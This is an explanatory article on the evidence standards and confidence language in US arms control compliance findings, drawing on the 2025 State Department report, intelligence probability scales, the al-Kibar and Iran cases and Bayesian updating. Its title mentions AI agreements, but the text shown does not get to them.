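# Evidence standards and confidence language in national arms control compliance findings, and their use for AI agreements

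## What a compliance finding is and who makes it

A compliance finding is a government's formal statement on whether a state has kept a specific obligation. The term is used in arms control, where states limit their weapons through treaties and pledges. Most of these agreements have no court to hear accusations of cheating, so governments judge one another, and some publish their findings. The best-known findings appear in an annual report by the US State Department. States that agreed to limit AI development would need the same kind of judgments.

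The April 2025 edition of the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* contains a typical example. The department writes that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and is in violation of Articles I and II of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, or the means to deliver them as weapons. Article II requires states to destroy any they already hold or turn them to peaceful use. The finding combines a factual claim, that the program exists, with a legal conclusion, that Russia has violated two articles of the treaty.

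The finding, which begins "The United States assesses", is one government's judgment. No court heard evidence from both sides, and no international body voted on it. Russia can reject it, as it has rejected earlier ones. When the 2021 edition of the report came out, Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova complained of a "lack of any conclusive evidence" and dismissed it as "information noise", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

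A national finding can still have legal consequences. The U.S. State Department notes that violations may give rise to remedies under international law, and the United States has used some. In 2023 it responded to what it called Russia's ongoing violations of New START, the 2010 treaty that capped both countries' long-range nuclear weapons. It stopped sending Russia the treaty's twice-yearly data and most notifications, withheld telemetry (flight data) from U.S. missile launches, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The United States described these steps as lawful countermeasures, and no third party had to confirm the violations before it took them.

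### The law behind the annual report

The first of these reports, issued in 1984, covered only the Soviet Union (U.S. State Department, 2020). The current legal basis is section 2593a of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Annual report to Congress*, which Congress enacted in 1994 and has amended several times since. It requires the President to send the report by April 15 each year to the foreign affairs, armed services and intelligence committees in each chamber. The report covers every arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament agreement or commitment in which the United States takes part.

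Congress asks for more than a list of offenders. For each agreement with open compliance questions, the report must include:

- a description of every significant issue, and of what the United States has done and plans to do to resolve it with the other state;
- an assessment of any damage to US security and other interests;
- recommendations for repairing that damage and reducing compliance problems.

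When a country breaks its commitments on the spread of nuclear weapons, the President must also assess the combined military significance of all the violations and list any actions taken or proposed in response. If a country falls short of its binding nonproliferation commitments in two consecutive reports, the second must include an assessment of what would compensate for the violations.

Another clause, which Congress added in 1999, sets the bar for inclusion well below a violation. The report must identify "each and every question that exists with respect to compliance by other countries", in unclassified form as far as practicable. The same amendment requires the executive branch to discuss a significant issue every year until it is resolved and Congress has a detailed account of how. This probably explains entries such as the one on Burma in the 2025 edition. The U.S. State Department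 writes there that the evidence does not support a conclusion that Burma violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2024. It reports no new concerns and refers readers to the 2011 and 2012 editions for earlier ones.

The report has not always met its April 15 deadline. The 2014 edition is dated July, though in 2020 the department issued a summary on April 15 (Kimball, 2020, *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*). In 2015 Congress added a requirement that if the President misses the deadline, the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies, must send the committees a separate assessment of other countries' adherence by June 15.

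No 2026 edition had turned up publicly as of late 2026, so the latest known report is the April 2025 edition, which covers calendar year 2024. Congress does not appear to have dropped the requirement, since the U.S. Code current through Public Law 119-102 still has the same deadline. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* also treated the April 2025 edition as the most recent, but it was published in February 2026, two months before the next edition was due. The President's duty under section 2593a is to submit the report to Congress, so the committees may have received one that the public has not seen.

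### Who drafts and who has to agree

The U.S. State Department writes the report and supplies the policy advice and legal expertise. It relies on the intelligence agencies and its own dealings with other countries for the facts. The department says a judgment draws on intelligence collection, cooperative verification (such as treaty inspections and data exchanges), open sources, diplomatic channels, and whatever the accused country itself provides. The U.S. State Department (2024) described the division of labor between the department and the intelligence agencies in the same words a year earlier.

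The Secretary of State needs the *concurrence*, or agreement, of the Director of National Intelligence to finish the report. Three other officials have a right only to *consultation*, meaning a chance to comment: the defense secretary, the energy secretary and the country's most senior military officer, who chairs the Joint Chiefs. On a plain reading of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of State could therefore finish the report over an objection from the Pentagon but not over one from the Director of National Intelligence.

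Until a 1998 amendment took effect in April 1999, the head of a separate Arms Control and Disarmament Agency prepared the report, and the intelligence chief was only one of several officials with a right to comment. The law still names the Director of Central Intelligence, but a later statute transferred that role to the Director of National Intelligence. The 1998 amendment gives some reason to trust findings more, because a Secretary of State who wanted to accuse a country on thin evidence would now need the agreement of the official whose agencies collected it. This check is limited because both officials serve the President, who submits the report. The law also does not specify whether the Director vouches for the legal conclusions as well as the facts.

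The State Department office responsible for the compliance report has changed its name more than once. Kimball's 2020 article credits the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. By 2024 the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability was responsible. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026), the under secretary in charge, told the Senate that the department merged that bureau with its nonproliferation counterpart in July 2025 to form the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. He said the two old bureaus were "often at odds with each other". The merged bureau will presumably produce any later edition of the report.

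Congress also requires a section on US compliance, and in the 2025 edition the U.S. State Department reports that the United States met all of its obligations in 2024. Review groups inside the Defense Department oversee that department's own compliance, and several agencies together review a case when another country formally raises a concern. Outside confirmation is rarer, but the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, verified the destruction of the declared US chemical weapons stockpile, completed in July 2023. In her 2021 complaint, Zakharova also accused Washington of suppressing its "own imperfect compliance", and a self-assessment is weak evidence against that charge.

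Congress oversees the process through hearings and budgets. It also funds the agencies that monitor and verify other countries' compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*. At times it has wanted information sooner than the annual report would provide it. A 2017 law gave the Director of National Intelligence 15 days to tell the committees about any Russian system the Director judged inconsistent with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a 1987 agreement that eliminated a class of US and Soviet ground-launched missiles. A 2014 law, reproduced in a note in the U.S. Code, provides for a separate notice from the Secretary of Defense to the President about foreign activity that may be inconsistent with an arms control treaty and would pose a significant threat to national security. The Pentagon can therefore report concerns outside the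 annual report, on which it has only a right to comment.

### The public report and its annexes

The 2025 report has a 51-page public version and annexes classified SECRET and TOP SECRET. The law calls for an unclassified report with classified annexes "as appropriate". It also requires a detailed summary of the intelligence on possible noncompliance, which must appear at least in the annexes.

The U.S. State Department warns that some findings and concerns may appear only in the annexes. The absence of a finding or concern from the public version is therefore weak evidence that a country is complying. For example, in the July 2014 edition the department announced that Russia had violated the INF Treaty's ban on ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. It also disclosed that earlier classified versions had noted concerns about Russia and the treaty. The public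 versions from 2011 to 2013 had mentioned no such concerns, as The Daily Signal, an outlet with links to the conservative Heritage Foundation, complained at the time.

The secrecy also makes the published findings hard to check. In 2020 the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized that year's report for offering little evidence. The 2025 entry on Russia's biological program is open to the same criticism. The public evidence consists largely of the Soviet program's history, Russia's refusal to open key military sites, its uninformative annual declarations, and a costly renovation of a military institute at Sergiyev Posad that once worked on weaponizing viruses. The department writes that such modernized facilities "could support" an offensive program, but they could also support defensive research, which the convention permits.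 The public text does not include the evidence needed to conclude that Russia "maintains" an offensive program. That evidence may well be in the annexes, but outside readers cannot check.

Some important findings appear in companion reports, which the Senate required as conditions of approving particular treaties. The reports on Russia's compliance with New START and on every country's compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention are appended to the main text, which only refers readers to them. A third report, on conventional forces in Europe, goes to Congress separately. New START expired in February 2026, but an edition covering 2025 would still have to address it because the treaty was in force throughout that year.

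### Violations, concerns and adherence

The U.S. State Department sorts its findings with a small set of defined terms that indicate whether the promise is legally binding and whether the United States has reached a determination.

| Term | Type of promise | What the United States has concluded | Example from the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, or non-compliance | Legally binding | An act or omission was contrary to the obligation | North Korea has an offensive biological weapons program |
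| Compliance concern | Legally binding | There is reason to believe the state may not have complied, but factual or legal doubt prevents a determination | China's military research on toxins has potential weapons applications |
| Non-adherence | Political | The state did not keep the commitment | Armenia did not hand over annual data on its armed forces |
| Adherence concern | Political | There is reason to believe the state may not have kept the commitment, but doubt prevents a determination | China and Russia may not be keeping to their moratoria on nuclear testing |

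A violation is something the United States "has determined" to be contrary to an obligation. The definition includes no percentage or standard of proof, and requires only that the government has reached a conclusion. Some findings use both terms. North Korea, for example, is "in violation" of its legally binding nuclear safeguards obligations and "not adhering" to the joint statement from the 2018 Singapore summit, which is not legally binding. Using "adherence" only for non-binding commitments is the department's own convention. Congress also applies the word to binding obligations in section 2593a.

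Two entries on the duty to get rid of old biological weapons show the difference between a violation and a concern. The United States believes that both China and the Soviet Union ran offensive programs, and neither China nor Russia has shown that it dismantled what it had. The department finds only Russia in violation of Article II, because it judges that the Soviet program "was absorbed, not dismantled". On China, it writes that it lacks sufficient information to determine whether the duty was met, so it did not treat the absence of proof of compliance as enough for a violation.

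The department also uses "concern" loosely. Most country entries have a section headed "Conduct giving rise to compliance concerns", including the entries on Russia's and North Korea's biological programs, where the finding is an outright violation. The grade is in the paragraph headed "Finding".

The U.S. State Department also makes no findings that relate solely to future compliance, though it watches for signs that a country may break an agreement later. Iran is an example. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programs, estimated that Iran held 182.3 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent as of late October 2024. The department writes that Iran has no credible peaceful purpose for its highly enriched stockpile, and that the stockpile could better position it to build a nuclear weapon. It nevertheless finds no violation of Article II of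 the NPT, which forbids Iran to make or acquire such a weapon, because it assesses that Iran did not manufacture one in 2024 and because enriching uranium does not by itself break the treaty. It does find a violation of Article III, which covers inspections, because Iran did not cooperate fully with the agency's investigations and did not hand over design information for new nuclear facilities.

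## Fixing the obligation before weighing the evidence

Before a government can find that a state broke a promise, it has to settle what the promise forbids and what the state did. Doubt about either can block a determination, and the U.S. State Department allows for both when it writes of "legal or factual uncertainty". More intelligence can resolve only the factual doubt, because even a perfect recording of an experiment would not show whether a loosely worded promise covers it.

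The table sorts four cases from the department's reports by whether the rule, the facts or both are open to dispute.

| | Facts clear | Facts unknown or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule clear | Uzbekistan did not hand over annual data on its armed forces | China may or may not have dismantled its old biological weapons program |
| Rule disputed | Iran withholds design information on new nuclear facilities and says it has suspended the rule that requires it | China may have run very small nuclear tests, and it is unclear how small a test its moratorium allows |

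The Uzbek case needs almost no analysis, because the only question is whether Uzbekistan sent its annual military data. Under the Vienna Document, a set of political commitments on military openness, European, Central Asian and North American states exchange data on their forces by December 15 each year. The State Department reports that Uzbekistan last sent its data in February 2003.

China's duty to get rid of old biological weapons is just as clear, but facts about what became of its program are missing. The department writes that China reportedly made weapons from anthrax, plague and ricin, among other agents, and that production took place at two sites that China has never identified in its annual declarations. Better evidence, rather than further legal argument, could settle this case.

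With Iran, by contrast, the dispute is over whether the obligation applied. Modified Code 3.1 of Iran's inspection arrangements requires it to send the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. In 2023 Iranian officials said publicly that they had chosen sites for new facilities, but by November 2024 the agency had received no designs. Iran does not claim to have sent them. It says that its implementation of the code "is suspended", which would mean that it did not owe the information yet. The agency replied that Iran cannot suspend or change the code on its own, and the United States agreed and found a violation.

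An accused state therefore cannot block a finding just by contesting the law. Only the doubts of the government making the finding matter, so that government could adopt a self-serving reading of a treaty, though in this case the body that administers the agreement shares the US reading.

### Obligations that are easier and harder to prove

A numerical limit seems the easiest obligation to judge because the reason for exceeding it doesn't matter. The New START treaty capped each side's deployed nuclear warheads at 1,550, so a 1,551st Russian warhead would have been a violation whether Russia deployed it as a threat or through a clerical error.

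However, judging compliance with a numerical limit requires counting. According to Ynetnews' *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026), New START allowed the United States and Russia to inspect each other's bases at short notice, but inspections stopped when the COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020 and never resumed. In *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, Ford (2020), then the assistant secretary of state performing the duties of the under secretary for arms control, could still write that US reports had consistently found Russia in compliance with the treaty. Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms*, an account of a later US report on the treaty, describes how analysts lost the baseline they needed to judge compliance once inspections and twice-yearly data updates stopped. The limit was as precise as ever, but the United States had become less able to tell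 whether Russia was keeping it. It could still tell immediately when a data update failed to arrive.

A duty to declare has the same advantage. Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, and the agreements that implement this require them to declare their nuclear facilities. Syria never declared a building at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, which was in ruins after September 2007. To find a violation, the U.S. State Department needed to show that the building was a nuclear reactor, which the IAEA judged "very likely", and that Syria had not reported it, which the IAEA could establish from its own files. The department did not need to show why Syria wanted a reactor, as it would have for a charge that Syria was trying to build a weapon.

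The department also kept the finding after President Bashar al-Assad left power in December 2024. The obligation belongs to the Syrian state, so a change of government does not remove it.

### When the rule turns on purpose

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, but no particular germ outright. A laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine could use the same strain and equipment as one that grows it for a weapon. Even if inspectors saw everything in both laboratories, they might not be able to tell which one was lawful.

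Analysts therefore have to infer the state's intent from circumstances such as military control, concealment, a past weapons program, or work on devices for spreading the agent. Most of these also have innocent explanations. Armies need vaccines, and a government may hide defensive research because the research would reveal which diseases its troops cannot withstand. Quantity is the most objective test in the text, since a stockpile can be too large for any vaccine program. But a state that can make an agent on demand does not need a stockpile, and the State Department cites "on demand production capacity" as one of its worries about Iran.

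The U.S. State Department's definition of a state biological warfare program shows how much has to be inferred. The country's leaders must have approved the effort, and its aim must be to obtain, develop, alter, make or keep biological agents that could serve as weapons. Satellites can photograph neither approval nor intention. The department adds that a program would probably include one or more of the following:

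- research, development, production or testing of agents or dispersal devices for use as a weapon;
- facilities that produce them or are intended to;
- training, doctrine or plans for using agents as a weapon;
- use or attempted use.

The entry on research still depends on purpose, so an analyst who finds a suspicious laboratory has to show what the work there is for. The same is true of a plant that has not yet produced anything. Written war plans or an attack would come much closer to proof. A confession would also help, as when Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons program, but governments cannot count on getting one.

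This definition comes from the department, not the convention, and is narrower than Article I, which covers agents without a peaceful justification whether or not the country's leaders approved the work. A state could therefore be violating the convention even if the department could not prove that it had a "program".

Iran's case shows the limits of the inference. The department assesses that Iran has not given up its intention to research and develop biological agents for offensive purposes, but admits that it has difficulty distinguishing some of Iran's permitted public health, pharmaceutical and defensive work from work that the convention would prohibit. The department writes that Iran could turn legitimate research toward producing lethal agents if its leaders demanded it, but does not know whether they have issued a directive to keep that option open. This lack of evidence about the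 leadership's decision probably helps explain why the department stops at a compliance concern. It suggests that full annual declarations under the convention might clarify matters. Iran has filed only two since 2011, both incomplete.

Judgments about purpose can also change while the visible activity stays much the same. Ford quotes the 2005 edition of the US report as judging that Russia maintained an offensive biological program. The 2010 edition noted that Russian entities were still doing dual-use research, which has both civilian and military applications, but found no indications that its purpose was inconsistent with the convention. The 2025 edition again finds an offensive program. The public findings do not show whether these changes came from new intelligence or from officials reassessing what they already had.

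### When the rule bans an end product

Article II of the NPT bars states without nuclear weapons from making or acquiring them, or from seeking or receiving help in making them. A state can lawfully do much of the preparatory work for a bomb, so the U.S. State Department does not treat Iran's uranium enrichment by itself as a violation. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, an agent without a peaceful justification is unlawful even if nobody has put it in a weapon.

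A ban on manufacture depends less on guesses about intent, but proof may come only when the state already has a weapon or is close to one. The clause on seeking help can cover some earlier steps, such as a request to a foreign supplier, and inspection duties under Article III cover others. Much of the treaty's practical value therefore comes from paperwork obligations that sound weaker than the ban, because governments can prove a violation of them before a bomb exists.

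Governments also have to establish whether the rule applied at the time. North Korea has tested six nuclear weapons, all of them after it announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003. Under Article II, which bans making nuclear weapons, the State Department writes that North Korea was in violation when it announced its withdrawal, not that it is in violation today. For 2024, the department relies on North Korea's inspection obligations, which it says survived the withdrawal notice, and on several political commitments.

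### Pledges and unratified treaties

A government can judge whether another has kept a political commitment, but a breach does not entitle it to legal remedies such as countermeasures. US officials did not always distinguish political commitments from binding obligations. Ford notes that the 1984 report accused the Soviet Union of "violations" of both.

Political commitments still need careful reading, because an export can be undesirable without breaking one. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement under which governments restrict exports of missile technology. The 2003 US report found that Russian entities had made transfers "contrary to" its criteria. Two years later, the department still saw problematic transfers but concluded that Russia's commitments did not directly preclude them.

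Treaties that a state has signed but not ratified fall in between. The state is not obliged to carry out the treaty's terms, but under the general law of treaties it should not defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" while its ratification is pending. The United States raised this kind of concern in the 1980s about the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1974, but it entered into force only in 1990. Until then, the question was whether Soviet tests were contrary to the treaty's object and purpose, which is harder to answer than whether a given explosion exceeded 150 kilotons. Joint US-Soviet experiments later resolved the US concern.

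The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 is in a similar position today. It bars "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*), but it has never entered into force, so its mechanisms for dealing with a suspected test are unavailable. China and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. An argument from the treaty's object and purpose would be awkward for the United States, which declared in 2018 that it would not seek ratification. The US compliance findings rest instead on the moratoria, the voluntary pledges not to test that the nuclear powers made in the 1990s.

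### The dispute over zero yield

The United States interprets its own moratorium as a ban on supercritical tests, which set off a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. It allows subcritical experiments, in which the reaction dies out. Britain and France also apply this zero-yield standard. In its report, the United States judges China and Russia by the same standard.

The choice of rule matters a great deal for very small tests. Suppose Russia set off a tiny supercritical explosion inside a sealed container. This would break a pledge to follow the zero-yield standard, but it would be lawful under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty because the yield would be far below the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. Russia would have to notify the United States under that treaty only if it expected nuclear energy to escape from the container.

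*Decoding the Latest U.S. Report on Arms Control* (2020), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, objected that the zero-yield standard is "neither internationally agreed nor legally binding". The moratoria are voluntary and the CTBT is not in force. CSIS concluded that it was difficult to consider the suspected Chinese and Russian tests in a compliance context at all.

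The US government has a good answer to the part of the criticism about binding law. It does not claim that the moratoria are binding, and it judges only "adherence" to them. In 2020 it also said that including them in the report was discretionary and that it was not assessing any state's compliance with the CTBT.

It is harder to settle whether states agreed on the standard. Kimball and Arms Control Today both write that the CTBT negotiations established it. The US government likewise points out that all five nuclear powers in those negotiations publicly accepted that the treaty would be "zero-yield", but it concedes that the negotiators never wrote down a definition of the term. Without a definition, the agreement left open whether "zero-yield" excluded the smallest supercritical experiments.

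China and Russia could use that gap as a defense, but they have publicly denied the conduct instead. In July 2020 the Russian Foreign Ministry said that Russia was still implementing the CTBT even though it was not in force, and that the US allegations lacked evidence, according to the state news agency TASS. China's embassy in Washington told Hansler and Atwood in 2026 that China adheres to its moratorium. Neither country defended small supercritical tests as permitted in these replies, though either could still privately hold a looser reading of the pledge.

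CSIS has the stronger argument where the suspected tests are extremely small. A finding that China fell short of the US standard would show that China did something the United States forbids itself to do. To show that China broke its own promise, the United States would also need evidence of how China understood that promise.

In February 2026 Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno made such a claim when he accused China's military of hiding nuclear tests because it "recognized these tests violate test ban commitments". Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) took those commitments to mean the 1996 moratorium. The word "violate" departs from the State Department's vocabulary for political commitments. If DiNanno is right about what the Chinese military believed, most of the legal doubt disappears. The details that another US official released later that month, reported in Los Angeles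 Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026), concerned seismic signals and Chinese secrecy, and China denies that it tested.

DiNanno also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. An explosion of that size would count as a nuclear test under any plausible reading of a moratorium, so the missing definition of zero yield would hardly matter. The dispute would be almost entirely about whether the explosion happened.

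## Stating how sure the analysts are

When a dispute is about whether something happened, as with the suspected Chinese nuclear test, analysts have to tell officials how far to trust the evidence. US intelligence agencies use two separate scales for this. They use likelihood terms, such as "likely", to state how probable an event is, and confidence levels (low, moderate or high) to state how well sourced and reasoned the judgment is.

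The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts who express a probability in words must choose from one of two sets of terms.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
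| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

The scale stops short of 0 and 100 percent, so it has no word for certainty. Some of its bands are wide; "likely," for example, covers 55 to 80 percent. ODNI discourages analysts from mixing the two sets of terms, because a reader could take "likely" and "probable" to mean different things.

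Confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources. ODNI names "high confidence" as an example but does not define the levels. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, defined them in a text box in its 2007 estimate on Iran, which Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, reproduces:

- High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality, or that the question allows a solid judgment. The judgment can still be wrong.
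- Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but is not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher level.
- Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that the analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

### Why "likely, with low confidence" makes sense

Suppose two analysts each see a 70 percent chance that a closed factory is making a banned chemical. One has several years of purchase records, air samples and reports from people who work there. The other has a single defector whose story fits what little else is known. Both would write "likely", but the first might report high confidence and the second low. If the defector turned out to be lying, the second analyst would have little evidence left, whereas the first could lose any one source and still have a case. An official who reads "low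 confidence" therefore learns that it may be worth looking for more evidence before acting.

In the 2007 Iran estimate, the agencies assessed with low confidence that Iran had "probably" imported at least some fissile material usable in a weapon. ODNI now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence, so today they would have to split that judgment into two sentences. In a 2019 paper that the government released in 2024, the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, traces this rule to complaints from senior officials.

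Some combinations of likelihood and confidence still make no sense. The university's paper calls "almost certainly" with low confidence "nonsensical", and arithmetic supports this. An analyst who puts a claim at 97 percent allows only a 3 percent chance of being wrong. If she also thought there was a 10 percent chance that further evidence would cut her estimate to 50 percent, those cases alone would imply a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so her 97 percent would be too high. An estimate of 70 percent would leave much more room for new evidence to change her mind.

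More broadly, the paper criticizes the agencies for never having agreed on what confidence levels measure. All of them emphasize source quality, but some also consider the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. The paper also describes an apparent default to "moderate" in most products, in which case "moderate confidence" often gives the reader very little information.

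### Kent's "serious possibility"

The effort to attach numbers to such words goes back to Sherman Kent, a CIA official who helped write the early national estimates. In March 1951, an estimate described a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

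Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) proposed five terms, each with a probability: "almost certain" (about 93 percent), "probable" (75), "chances about even" (50), "probably not" (30) and "almost certainly not" (7). Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

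Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", objected that he was giving language false precision. He gave up hope of a fixed vocabulary, but Directive 203 later imposed one much like his. Kent's scheme had no separate measure of confidence.

### How readers interpret the words

A standard vocabulary helps only if readers know what the words stand for. To test whether they do, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia, eight sentences from US intelligence reports. One forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see the words alone, with a link to the directive's table, with percentages that appeared when they hovered over a term, or with percentages in brackets beside the term. Participants then gave their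 lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the writers meant.

The researchers measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. The overlap averaged 32 percent for people who saw only the words and 66 percent for people who saw the percentages in brackets. The link and the hover feature made little difference.

The measure gave low scores to readers whose ranges were narrower than the official one. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60 to 75 percent would score only 60, even though that whole range lies within the official 55 to 80 percent. Mandel and Irwin reanalyzed the data in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021) by measuring how much of each reader's range fell inside the official range.

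| Format | Average overlap, original measure | Average overlap, reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% |
| Link to the table | Little better than words only | 60% |
| Percentages on hovering | Little better than words only | 60% |
| Percentages in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Printing the percentages beside the words was the best format on both measures. Even so, on average almost a fifth of the range those readers gave fell outside the printed percentages. Their own views of the subject may have been one reason. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with sentences from climate reports, in which the researchers suggested that readers' existing beliefs, such as their politics, affected how they read the terms. In that study, people who could click on a table of definitions did so only about one time in eight.

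These participants were not diplomats or cabinet officials, who might know the scale better. But governments publish compliance findings partly to persuade foreign governments and the public, who may have learned a different scale. Britain has its own scale, and NATO defines "likely" as 60 to 90 percent, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

### Four claims about one building in Syria

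A single case can include claims with very different levels of support. On April 24, 2008, US officials briefed reporters on a building at al-Kibar, Syria, that Israel had bombed the previous September. The transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), gives separate confidence levels for four claims.

| Claim | Confidence | Main evidence |
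|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Dozens of photographs from inside and outside, which matched satellite images |
| Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear work for about a decade | High | Visits by senior staff from North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex, among other contacts |
| North Korea helped to build this reactor | Medium at the time of the strike, then higher | A design like Yongbyon's, a cargo shipment probably bound for the site, and North Korean activity after the strike |
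| The reactor was for a weapons program | Low | No other plausible use for its plutonium |

The officials nevertheless believed the fourth claim and had told President George W. Bush so. They had reached it by elimination. The building had no power lines, and it was less suitable for research than facilities Syria already had, which left making plutonium for weapons as its purpose. But they had found no work on a weapon, and no plant in the area that could separate plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel. One official explained that the low rating was "not more or less sure" and reflected only that less evidence supported the claim.

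The officials had high confidence that the Syrian site was a reactor and low confidence only that it was for weapons. This distinction was difficult to convey. The next day, Democracy Now!'s *Admin Shares Intel on Alleged Syrian Nuke Site* (2008) cited a Washington Post report that US intelligence had only "low confidence" that the site "played a role in a Syrian nuclear program".

Separate confidence levels for each claim are particularly useful in compliance findings, because different obligations depend on different claims. The finding that Syria failed to declare the reactor depended only on the first claim, so the low confidence in the fourth did not weaken it.

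### The 2007 Iran estimate

Readers misunderstood the 2007 estimate on Iran even though it opened with a high-confidence judgment, that Iran had halted its "nuclear weapons program" in the fall of 2003. A footnote defined the program as weapon design work and covert uranium conversion and enrichment. This definition excluded Iran's declared enrichment, which was continuing despite UN Security Council sanctions meant to stop it. Producing enough highly enriched uranium was the slowest part of making a bomb, and the halt did not change the agencies' estimate of when Iran could do so.

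Much of the public debate ignored the footnote and the second half of the opening sentence, which stated with moderate-to-high confidence that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory", and Bush later wrote that momentum for new sanctions had faded.

Treverton attributes the trouble partly to a late change of audience. The agencies wrote for senior officials who knew the subject, and on November 27 the agency heads decided not to publish the key judgments. Bush released them on December 3, partly because his administration expected them to leak. The published version included the box explaining likelihood and confidence, which the agencies had adopted after misjudging Iraq's weapons in 2002. But readers were confused about what "nuclear weapons program" covered, so a clearer confidence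 level would not have helped. At the al-Kibar briefing a few months later, a senior intelligence official regretted the agencies' "unfortunate choice of words".

The judgment held up better than its wording. Treverton writes that the agencies never retracted the main findings, and senior officials repeated them until at least early 2012. The agencies had revised an earlier judgment, however. In 2005 they assessed with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, but two years later, after receiving significant new intelligence, they wrote that they did not know whether it currently intended to. High confidence describes the evidence available at the time, so later evidence can still overturn the judgment.

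### How much new evidence should change an estimate

ODNI expects analysts to explain how new information changed a judgment. The directive gives no method for calculating the change, but probability theory does. Let V mean that a state violated an obligation, N that it did not, and E that analysts observed a certain piece of evidence. P(V|E) is the probability of a violation given the evidence, and P(E|V) is the probability of the evidence given a violation.

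The probability that V and E are both true can be written in two ways, and the same goes for N and E:

P(V|E) × P(E) = P(E|V) × P(V)

P(N|E) × P(E) = P(E|N) × P(N)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(E):

P(V|E) / P(N|E) = (P(V) / P(N)) × (P(E|V) / P(E|N))

The left side is the *posterior odds*, the odds of a violation after seeing the evidence. On the right, the first fraction is the *prior odds*, the odds before seeing it. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a violation occurred than if it did not. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

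Suppose analysts start with a 10 percent probability that a state is cheating. An indicator, such as an unusual pattern of purchases, appears in 90 percent of cases with a violation (its hit rate) and 5 percent of cases without one (its false alarm rate). The prior odds are 1 to 9, and the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. If the analysts observe the indicator, the posterior odds are 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, a probability of about 67 percent.

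Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such cases, 100 would involve violations, and the indicator would appear in 90 of them. It would also appear in 45 of the 900 innocent cases. Of the 135 cases with the indicator, 90, or about 67 percent, would involve violations.

A violation is now "likely" in the directive's terms. This is enough for a public accusation only if the probability is above the charging threshold, the level above which accusing is judged better than staying silent. If analysts look for the indicator and do not find it, the probability of a violation falls to about 1 percent.

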